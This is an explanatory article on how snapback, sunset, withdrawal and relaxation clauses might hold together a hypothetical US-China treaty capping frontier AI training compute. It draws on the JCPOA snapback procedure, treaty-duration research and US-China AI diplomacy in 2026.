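# Snapback and Sunset Clauses in International AI Agreements

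## What these clauses do, and where AI diplomacy stands

States write snapback and sunset clauses into international agreements to deal with broken promises and changed circumstances. A snapback clause automatically restores suspended penalties after a party gives notice of a breach, unless a decision to stop their return comes first. A sunset clause ends an agreement, or part of it, on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Negotiators have used both in arms control, sanctions and trade, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance now ask whether either could hold together an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems. Such an agreement would be conditional, meaning that each side's restraint or benefit would last only while stated conditions held.

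### Why a promise of restraint is hard to keep

Two states may each fear what the other could build, and both may prefer that neither develop AI beyond a certain level. Yet each would do better, at least for a while, if it went beyond that level and the other did not. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If one state cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they choose only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

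States face this choice repeatedly, which can make the bargain hold. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, and let k be the number of periods for which a breach goes unanswered. Cheating yields 4 in each of those k periods and 1 in every later period, because the other side starts to race as well. Keeping the bargain yields 3 in every period. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if δ^k is at least 1/3. A government with δ = 0.9 would keep the bargain even if a breach stayed hidden for ten periods, whereas one with δ = 0.7 would do so for no more than three. The exact thresholds depend on these arbitrary payoffs, but the general result does not. The less a government values the future of the arrangement, the faster the other side has to catch it cheating. A fast-moving technology lowers δ, since a government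 may think that a short lead now will settle the contest.

Penalties help, though perhaps less than one would hope. If the violator loses a further 2 in every period after the other side responds, the threshold drops from 1/3 to 1/5, and the government with δ = 0.7 now keeps its word at delays of up to four periods. Even this gain assumes that the penalty is imposed, and those who would have to impose it may be the violator's allies or may have grown used to trading with it.

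The calculation also treats each government as a single player that wants the same thing from year to year. But governments lose elections and change their minds, and no court can reliably force a major power to honour a treaty it has come to dislike. A state that signs today therefore cannot guarantee that it will comply later, and its partners know this when they decide how much to concede in return.

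### Snapback, sunset, withdrawal and relaxation

Under an ordinary sanctions procedure, somebody has to propose a penalty and gather the votes for it, so a single member with a veto can protect a violator. Snapback shifts the burden to members who want to block the penalties. A complaint or a finding of breach, called the trigger, starts the return of penalties, which then take effect unless enough members vote to stop them, a rule known as a reverse vote. The best-known example is Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers (the JCPOA). Under the resolution, UN sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

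Snapback depends on the difference between suspending a penalty and ending it. A government that suspends an export control leaves the rule on its books but stops applying it, for instance by issuing a general licence for the goods, and can start applying it again the next day. If the government repeals the rule instead, officials have to draft a new one to bring the control back, and every exporter who has profited in the meantime can lobby against it. The drawback of suspension is that a firm deciding whether to build its business around imported chips will place less value on a supply that could stop within a month, so the other side will concede less for a suspension than for a repeal.

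Sunset clauses are common in trade. The current tariff truce between the United States and China, for example, will lapse after 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after a notice period and sometimes only for stated reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Withdrawal and expiry can both end an agreement, but a party that withdraws has to announce it and take the blame, whereas a party that wants out of an expiring agreement need only refuse to renew it.

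A relaxation condition is a stated condition that, once met, loosens the agreement's limits. For instance, the parties to an AI agreement might promise to raise a training limit tenfold once evaluators from several countries confirm that an agreed safety method works on the models then in use.

What separates these provisions is mostly the default, that is, what happens when the parties cannot agree on anything.

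| Provision | If the parties do nothing | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback, after notice of a breach | Penalties return | Enough votes to keep them suspended |
| Sunset clause | The agreement ends on its date | A joint decision to renew |
| Withdrawal clause | The agreement continues | Notice from one party, which then leaves |
| Relaxation condition | The limits stay in place | Evidence that the condition holds |

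Rivals often fail to agree, so the choice of default may matter more than anything else in the text.

### An example agreement

These provisions are easier to judge in a specific agreement. The example agreement used here is invented and deliberately simple. In it, the United States, China and several other states accept a compute cap, which limits the computation anyone may use in a training run for an AI model to 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). A technical body handles verification by monitoring large computing sites, gathering evidence and judging whether each party is complying. In return for the cap, the states that restrict exports of advanced chips suspend those controls for as long as it holds.

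A good data-centre chip of 2023 could sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second on a training job. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the cap, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months, and 100,000 would need about one month. Some existing models have already exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the agreement would do more than freeze training at its present scale. Negotiators of a real agreement would have to decide whether companies could keep using and building on those models, and the companies that own them would presumably push for lenient terms.

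This bargain could easily include any of these provisions. With a snapback clause, the chip controls would return after notice of a training run above the cap unless the parties voted to stop them. With a sunset clause, the whole arrangement would end after a set period, for example three years, unless the parties renewed it. With relaxation conditions, the arrangement would have no end date, and the cap would rise as the parties met agreed tests.

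The suspended penalty, chip controls, works only against China. If an American company broke the cap, restoring them would punish the wrong country, so China would need a penalty of its own to hold in reserve. One candidate is export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that China used these controls in response to American tariffs in 2025. The example agreement contains no such counterpart, but a real one probably would.

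### US-China diplomacy in December 2026

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training. The United States and China have only a dialogue, a promised channel for reporting incidents, and a few spoken understandings.

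The channel began as a US proposal for an AI incident alert system, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The two sides therefore did not discuss the exchange at the centre of the example agreement. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington and finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September.

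That night the White House released a fact sheet on what the two sides had agreed. They would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, quickly set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

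Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American AI to a country that was behind, according to CBS News. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the example agreement. A compute cap is a brake, and a body that monitors large computing sites would require the United States to open them to some foreign scrutiny.

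The November meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, looked likely to produce more. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the line was not yet operational and contact still ran mainly through senior officials, according to Voice of America (VOA, 2026), citing Reuters.

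Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The clearest addition was an understanding on weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action, and that AI should not be able to launch one by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than what Xi accepted two years earlier, when he and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly recorded. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, so outsiders depend on Bessent's account of it. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).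 The Chinese wording, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted from the state news agency Xinhua, is more general, with Xi calling on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by WGCU. When an NBC interviewer asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he conceded that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, from the Romanian outlet Realitatea. The announcement is still a change of tone from September, but it may be less of a reversal than it seems. Trump told the APEC summit that same week that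 he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a private arrangement between two leaders is compatible with that position.

The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have brought the channel into operation. The Straits Times reported afterward that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore it, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

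Meanwhile, the United States has moved away from suspending its chip restrictions. On 16 November the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, though Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne. The United States therefore at least still has a penalty to suspend under the example agreement.

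Much of the present calm also depends on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A treaty is supposed to reduce that dependence on particular leaders. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents need not step into every dispute. That capacity develops slowly even in older fields. In early December, the two militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time shortly afterwards, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

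In the other current initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 in November 2027. His proposals include human control of AI systems, incident reporting by developers and independent assessment of how companies manage risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Few people know what form the compact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

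Anyone who wants a binding limit on frontier AI is therefore starting almost from scratch, and has to decide what would hold such a limit in place. Some favour penalties that return automatically, because they expect a penalty that needs fresh agreement to come late or never. Others prefer a fixed expiry date, so that governments unwilling to accept a permanent limit can sign a short one and revise it as the technology changes. Supporters of an open-ended agreement, the form that some published treaty drafts take, would keep the limits until stated conditions for relaxing them are met, because they fear that a deadline would end the restraint while the danger remained. Still others are sceptical of penalties altogether. They argue that states will hold back only as far as they fear what an uncontrolled system would do to them, and that diplomats should work on that shared interest.

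## The case for automatic return of penalties

The case for snapback starts with the fact that a veto can protect a violator under ordinary procedures. A UN Security Council sanctions resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the UN Security Council to penalize violations. In a comparison with limits on computing, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Council may impose sanctions after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report a violation. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, but the Council did not agree on broad sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

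Supporters of snapback want governments to decide on penalties earlier, while they are still negotiating. No state has broken the agreement at that stage, so voting for a penalty doesn't accuse anyone. A state that would later protect a violator may also want the deal enough to give up its veto over a penalty that it hopes will never be needed. It would have much less reason to do so after a breach. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran got Russia and China to give up their vetoes in advance and so "managed to flip the veto around", as Kelemen (2015) put it while covering the vote for the American broadcaster NPR.

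### The procedure in Resolution 2231

Two texts set out the procedure. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA cover disputes among its participants. Paragraphs 10 to 15 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which includes the JCPOA as an annex, cover what the Council does next.

Suppose France believed that Iran was enriching more uranium than the deal allowed. It would first complain to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the participants, which would have 15 days to settle the matter. France could then go to the foreign ministers, who would have another 15 days. Either country could also ask a three-member Advisory Board for an opinion, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side would choose one member, and the third would be independent. The board would have 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the Joint Commission would then consider for up to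 five days. If France was still dissatisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so. The draft needs the usual nine votes and no veto, and France could veto it. If the Council does not adopt a resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Until then, France could still stop the process by telling the Council that the two sides had resolved the issue.

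| Step | Who deals with it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Joint Commission | 15 days, or longer by consensus |
| Referral | Foreign ministers, the Advisory Board, or both at once | 15 days, though ministers can extend theirs by consensus |
| Last attempt to settle | Joint Commission, with the board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| Notification | Security Council | 30 days |

Without extensions, the sequence takes at most 65 days. Extensions need consensus, so Iran could not prolong the early stages without France's agreement. Iran's supporters on the Council could not preserve sanctions relief by refusing to vote, because the sanctions return if the Council does nothing. Seven abstentions would defeat the draft, as would a veto. Germany has no veto, so it would have needed either seven abstentions or a veto from a permanent member.

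The drafters also tried to protect companies that had traded with Iran in good faith. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the date of return, provided that the work under those contracts was consistent with both the JCPOA and the earlier resolutions that had imposed the sanctions. On a plain reading, a company halfway through a contract for something those resolutions prohibited could not rely on the clause to finish the job. The clause seems to protect past business better than future deliveries.

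The power to bring back sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the resolution would terminate and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. That was ten years after the JCPOA took effect on 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Council endorsed it. For the 30 days to end before the resolution did, a participant had to notify the Council by about mid-September 2025, and if it used all 35 days of the earlier stages, it had to complain by mid-August. The E3 gave notice on 28 August. The sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China have refused to recognise them.

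### Why Iran and the Western powers accepted it

The Obama administration expected to lose the sanctions gradually if the United States rejected the deal. In a speech at American University, published by the White House as *Remarks by the President on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), President Barack Obama argued that American allies would not keep enforcing sanctions for another five, ten or fifteen years just because Congress told them to, and that China and Russia were even less likely to. These countries had joined the sanctions to stop an Iranian bomb, and some had lost billions of dollars in trade. Three weeks earlier, Obama had said that if the United States rejected the deal, sanctions would unravel "with little ability to reimpose them". Snapback therefore let his administration trade away sanctions it expected to lose anyway, while keeping for ten years the power to restore them without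 Russian or Chinese consent. Obama was trying to win over a sceptical Congress and had good reason to make the alternative look bad, but the sanctions did depend on other countries' cooperation.

Iran wanted relief from sanctions that had shrunk its economy, and Obama estimated that it would regain access to about $56 billion of its own money abroad. The wording may also have helped. The resolution "terminated" the earlier sanctions, and Iran's delegate emphasised that word when he spoke after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). But the sanctions could return within weeks, so each government could describe the same clause to its own public in the way that suited it.

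Iran's foreign minister at the time, Mohammad Javad Zarif, has since defended the clause as better than what it replaced. According to NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov*, he says Russia and France had wanted to suspend the UN sanctions for only six months at a time. In the version quoted by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, US Secretary of State John Kerry brought a paper under which each suspension would renew itself unless two Council members asked for another vote. Iran would have faced about twenty renewals over ten years, apparently without anyone needing to accuse it of a breach, whereas the final clause required an accusation.

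Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, gave a different account in September 2025. He said that the clause came out of direct talks between Kerry and Zarif, and that Iran agreed only because it was confident it would never violate the deal (Iran Watch, *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions*, 2025). Both men gave their accounts after the sanctions had returned, and each had blame to avoid, so the accounts are weak evidence of who devised the clause. Some of Zarif's defence is also hard to reconcile with the text. Iran International reports that he said the clause was meant to stop any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. It did stop Russia from blocking them, but it allowed the United States, Britain or France to restore them with a single veto.

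Lavrov's explanation is nevertheless plausible, because a government that means to comply gives up little by accepting a harsh penalty for breach. Iran also warned that it would treat any return of sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments. But it had no protection against an American exit, and the United States withdrew in 2018 without triggering any suspended penalty against itself.

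### When a penalty deters

Snapback is supposed to deter breaches by making the penalty more certain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a promise backed by a penalty is credible only if the penalty outweighs what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise such a government could pretend to accept the limit and break it when the time was right. A potential violator will also discount the penalty by its chances of escaping it. The condition for deterrence is therefore

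d × a × C > G

where d is the chance that the others detect the breach, a is the chance that they then apply the penalty, C is what the penalty costs the violator, and G is what it gains from the breach.

A state would gain 10 from a violation, and faces a penalty of 20 and a 0.8 chance of detection. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the penalty is to be applied if it is caught. If it thinks the chance is 0.4, it expects to lose 0.8 × 0.4 × 20 = 6.4, less than its gain, so it cheats. If it thinks the chance is 0.9, it expects to lose 14.4, so it complies. The threshold is 0.625. Negotiators could instead leave the chance at 0.4 and increase the penalty, but it would have to exceed 31, an increase of more than half. Larger penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them, so it makes sense to make penalties more certain before making them larger.

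A reverse vote could raise the chance of a penalty from 0.4 to 0.9. Suppose that under ordinary voting three permanent members would support the penalty and the other two might veto it, each letting it through with a probability of 0.63. Both must let it through, so if they decide independently, the chance is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4. Under a reverse vote, any one of the three supporters can bring the penalty back by giving notice and vetoing continued relief. If each is willing to do so with a probability of only 0.54, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.46³, or about 0.9.

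This calculation is weakest in assuming that the three supporters act independently. If they are close allies who always act together, the chance that the penalty returns is only 0.54, so the expected loss is about 8.6 and the violator cheats after all. A reverse vote prevents the violator's friends from blocking the penalty, but it doesn't help when the complainants themselves hesitate. It also raises only a, the chance that the penalty returns. With a detection chance of 0.8 and a penalty of 20, the expected loss can't exceed 16 even if the penalty is certain to return, so a government that valued the breach at 17 would go ahead. Patell and Guest think this could easily happen with powerful AI, because a country far enough ahead might come to regard sums that are very large today as trivial.

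### The procedure in the example agreement

The same steps fit the example agreement with few changes. Suppose the technical body reports that a Chinese company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the cap. The United States complains, and a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory panel take up the case in turn. If they fail to settle it, the United States notifies the parties, who have 30 days to vote on keeping the chip controls suspended. The agreement would have to give the United States a veto in that vote, which would let it restore the controls by day 65.

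China would presumably want the same right to give notice and veto, applied to whatever penalty it held in reserve against American breaches. Giving both countries this right would close the gap that Iran discovered in 2018, but it would also let either rival end the agreement by accusing the other. The evidence an accusation should require is a separate problem.

Chip controls also differ from UN sanctions in that they are national rules, whereas Security Council sanctions bind every UN member. The United States could restore its own controls at any time without asking anyone. The clause would therefore partly restrain Washington, which would promise not to restore its controls before making a complaint and waiting for the set period to end. That promise has some value to Chinese buyers. As a penalty, the clause would matter mainly because it would commit other exporting states to restore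 their controls too. If Washington restored its controls and another exporter did not, Chinese companies could buy from that exporter instead.

Each exporting government could write the automatic return of penalties into its own law when it joined. For example, it could issue a general licence for chip sales that expires 30 days after notification unless the parties vote to continue it. Officials who wanted to protect sales would then have to act publicly to keep the licence in force, whereas under ordinary rules they could quietly delay a new control.

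The agreement would need more carefully drafted rules for existing contracts than the 2015 deal had. A Chinese cloud company might have ordered 50,000 chips and received 20,000 when notice of a breach arrives. If the agreement protects the whole order, deliveries continue for months after the breach, and buyers have a reason to place the largest orders they can as early as possible. If it protects nothing, sellers may face claims over chips they have already shipped. A sensible rule would let the company keep and pay for the 20,000 chips it has received but block delivery of the rest.

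The timetable is the bigger difficulty. At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, a violator that kept 100,000 chips running from the day of the complaint could perform about 2.25 × 10^26 more operations before the controls came back on day 65. Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that even a looser arrangement, in which the US and China declare and monitor large training runs, would need a rapid challenge process. He points out that once a company has trained and copied the prohibited model, detection can inform the other side but comes too late to warn it. Cutting the procedure to 15 days would reduce the extra computation to about half of one cap-sized run, but it would give the accused company very little time to show that the technical body had made a mistake.

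### A penalty too large to use

Critics can object that a penalty that ends all relief at once may be too large for anyone to use. In Iran's case, all six old resolutions came back together, including an expired arms embargo and an expired ban on missile and drone transfers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when the E3 began the process. There was no smaller automatic penalty for a smaller breach. Since Iran had warned that it would abandon its commitments in response, a complainant had to expect that punishing one violation would end all the limits Iran still observed.

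With the payoffs used earlier, a government that ends the bargain and returns to a race loses 2 per period, so it is unlikely to do so over a breach that lowers its payoff by 0.5. The violator can work this out too. Suppose a small breach would gain it 2, and it puts the chance that anyone would use the full penalty over something so minor at 0.05. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so the violator benefits from the breach and can then try more small ones.

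The usual reply is to divide the penalty into steps. A penalty of only 4, applied with a probability of 0.9, gives the same violator an expected loss of about 2.9, which is enough to deter the small breach. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on consequences that rise from enhanced inspection to the suspension of reciprocal market access. Patell and Guest add that a penalty can vary in how long it lasts and how quickly it fades. A simple scale for the example agreement might look like this.

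| Breach | Automatic response | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A company withholds records from the technical body | Extra inspections at all its sites | Six months |
| A declared run exceeds the cap by less than half | New chip licences stop, but existing deliveries continue | One year |
| A larger run, or any concealed run above the cap | All suspended controls return | Until the parties vote to lift them |

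The smaller steps could also begin sooner. A state will demand very strong evidence before it accepts an automatic penalty that could cripple its industry, since a rival might try to fake that evidence. It may accept weaker evidence if the worst outcome is six months of inspections. The parties could therefore allow the first step to begin within days and keep the longer procedure for the last one.

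Stepped penalties also have problems. A company that expects to earn more from a run at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP than it would lose in a year without new chips may treat the penalty as a fee. The parties could move repeat offenders up the scale, but that helps little if one run is all the company needs. They would also argue about which step a breach belongs to, and a violator's friends could press for the lowest. If moving from one step to the next required an ordinary vote, the protector could again veto it, so each step would need its own reverse vote.

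A large penalty can also help when nobody wants to use it, because it makes a milder one easier to agree on. Before the deadline in the Iran procedure, the Council could still adopt a milder resolution that restored, say, only the arms embargo. Russia could have vetoed that resolution, but the full sanctions would then have returned. A protector therefore has reason to accept the milder penalty, and a complainant that wants to save the agreement has reason to offer it. Iran declared that even a partial return of sanctions would release it from its commitments, perhaps to prevent this kind of compromise. China could make the same declaration about chip controls, so negotiators would need it to accept in writing that the smaller penalties leave the compute cap in force.

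## The case for a fixed expiry date

A snapback clause helps a government whose partner has broken the agreement, but not one that regrets signing even though its partner has complied. A compute cap could easily cause that regret. Algorithms and training data would keep improving under the cap, and nobody can say today whether American or Chinese companies would gain more. A government that expects to be bound by the cap for decades may therefore refuse to sign. Advocates of sunset clauses would let it sign for a few years and then reconsider.

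### Insurance against a bad bargain

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, formalized this argument. In her model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains between them, but they learn this as the agreement runs and can then renegotiate. The less they know at the start, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she argued that states use finite terms more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome.

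Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, one state would gain 3 units a year from a cap and the other would lose 2, and each thinks it is equally likely to gain or lose. On average, each expects to gain 0.5 a year. But if both governments are cautious and count losses double, a permanent agreement is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5 a year to each, so neither signs.

Now suppose the agreement expires after three years, by which time both sides know who is winning, and they split the joint gain of 1 equally each year from then on. If each side values each year at 0.9 of the year before, it loses about 1.4 in today's terms over the first three years and gains about 3.6 over the later ones. Each side comes out roughly 2.3 ahead, so both sign unless they would lose more than that by renegotiating.

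This argument depends on the parties being able to renegotiate after three years. If they could only continue on the old terms or stop, the loser would stop, and neither would have signed. The winner agrees to share because the loser can let the agreement lapse.

Koremenos also argues that noise, her term for random variation in outcomes, weakens the case for renegotiation. If a Chinese company released a far better model two years into the cap, officials would struggle to tell whether the cap had favoured China or the company had been lucky. If the agreement had a short term, they would spend money and effort on new talks without having learned much.

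A limited term may also make the first round of bargaining easier. *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper by Koremenos (2009), recounts the political scientist James Fearon's argument that a long future together gives states a reason to keep an agreement but also makes them fight harder over the terms, because they will live with them for longer. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found support for this in a random sample of agreements. Those without a finite term, or some other feature that kept them short, took twice as long to negotiate. States may reserve open-ended terms for weightier matters that would take longer anyway, so an expiry date would not necessarily halve the time needed to negotiate an AI agreement. Even a smaller reduction would be useful while companies keep training larger models.

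### How common end dates are

Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of agreements from the UN Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged which problems each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its provisions. Of the 145 agreements in the 2009 version, 66 percent involved uncertainty about the "state of the world", meaning that developments outside the parties' control could change what each gained. The share was 80 percent for economic agreements, 68 percent for security, 48 percent for the environment and 43 percent for human rights.

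The sample later grew to 234 agreements. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, the typical agreement in the sample has a finite term, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. This pattern fits the theory, since economic agreements also face uncertainty most often. Koremenos makes a stronger claim in the same chapter, that a finite term is necessary for an agreement when uncertainty is high.

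That stronger claim is harder to establish. The sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show how many others failed because nobody offered an expiry date. Koremenos discusses this selection problem in an appendix to the book. The coders also had to use background research to infer how uncertain the parties were, because negotiators do not always leave a record of what worried them.

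Koremenos's case study of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), shows more directly how an end date can settle a dispute. The agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would expire. Later agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have stayed out of an indefinite agreement, because it was departing from its free-market principles only to keep its Latin American neighbours stable during the Cold War.

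She concludes that the right measure is how long the cooperation lasts, and that a series of short agreements can last longer than any one of them. She also warns against treating a permanent treaty as a deeper commitment, since some governments accept permanence only because the treaty requires little of them.

A coffee producer with too small a quota in 1962 could win a larger one in 1968, but a state that falls behind in AI during a three-year term may never catch up, even if it renegotiates the agreement. Still, governments have wanted end dates even in agreements with very high stakes. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained hard with the non-nuclear states over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last, and eventually compromised on a finite term.

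### Leaving before the term is up

A withdrawal clause gives a single state similar insurance. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a sample of 142 treaties and found an exit clause in 60 percent of them, as Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most clauses that required notice set it at twelve or six months, and the large majority did not oblige the departing state to give a reason.

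The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also sets a default notice period of twelve months for treaties that allow withdrawal without specifying a period. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from that default, so negotiators seem to choose the notice period deliberately. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a long notice period should discourage sudden opportunism, because a state has to wait before it is free of its obligations. In an AI agreement, it would also give the other parties time to restart their own programmes.

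Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, which can persuade more states to join and accept deeper commitments. But states that expect a partner to leave have less reason to invest in complying. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. Under the example agreement, a government that expected its rival to leave might insist on a cap well above 10^26 FLOP, so that it would have less catching up to do when the cap ended.

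### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) asks what should loosen or end the compute cap in a treaty draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, a cap similar to the one in the example agreement. Finke surveys earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets a condition that would void the entire treaty once met. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

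The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some weaker states that could still develop frontier AI stay outside. It also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI hardware, so a violator mainly risks its reputation, and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Finally, it assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially. Trump's remark about not putting on brakes suggests that Washington does not yet fear AI that much, though Finke argues that a government willing to negotiate a cap at all probably would.

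Finke rates seven types of relaxation condition on four criteria, listed here from highest-ranked to lowest. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies try to meet it only on paper or opponents try to block it. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how far a state remains free to leave if its assessment of AI changes. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. *Precedent* is the record of similar conditions in earlier treaties.

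| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
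| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and at least one is unsettled, since Finke describes the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but rates it as medium. Without a condition for ending the agreement, the parties could still end it by unanimous consent, but it might continue long after the danger had passed. A time limit is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats, but it scores low on accuracy because AI may be as dangerous on the expiry date as it was at the start.

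Withdrawal after extraordinary events preserves the most freedom, but governments can disagree about whether an event qualifies. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because systems that behave well under a cap may be followed by more dangerous ones once it is lifted. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project would let its members slow down without fear of being overtaken, but it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and any state whose membership was required could delay relaxing the cap by refusing to join.

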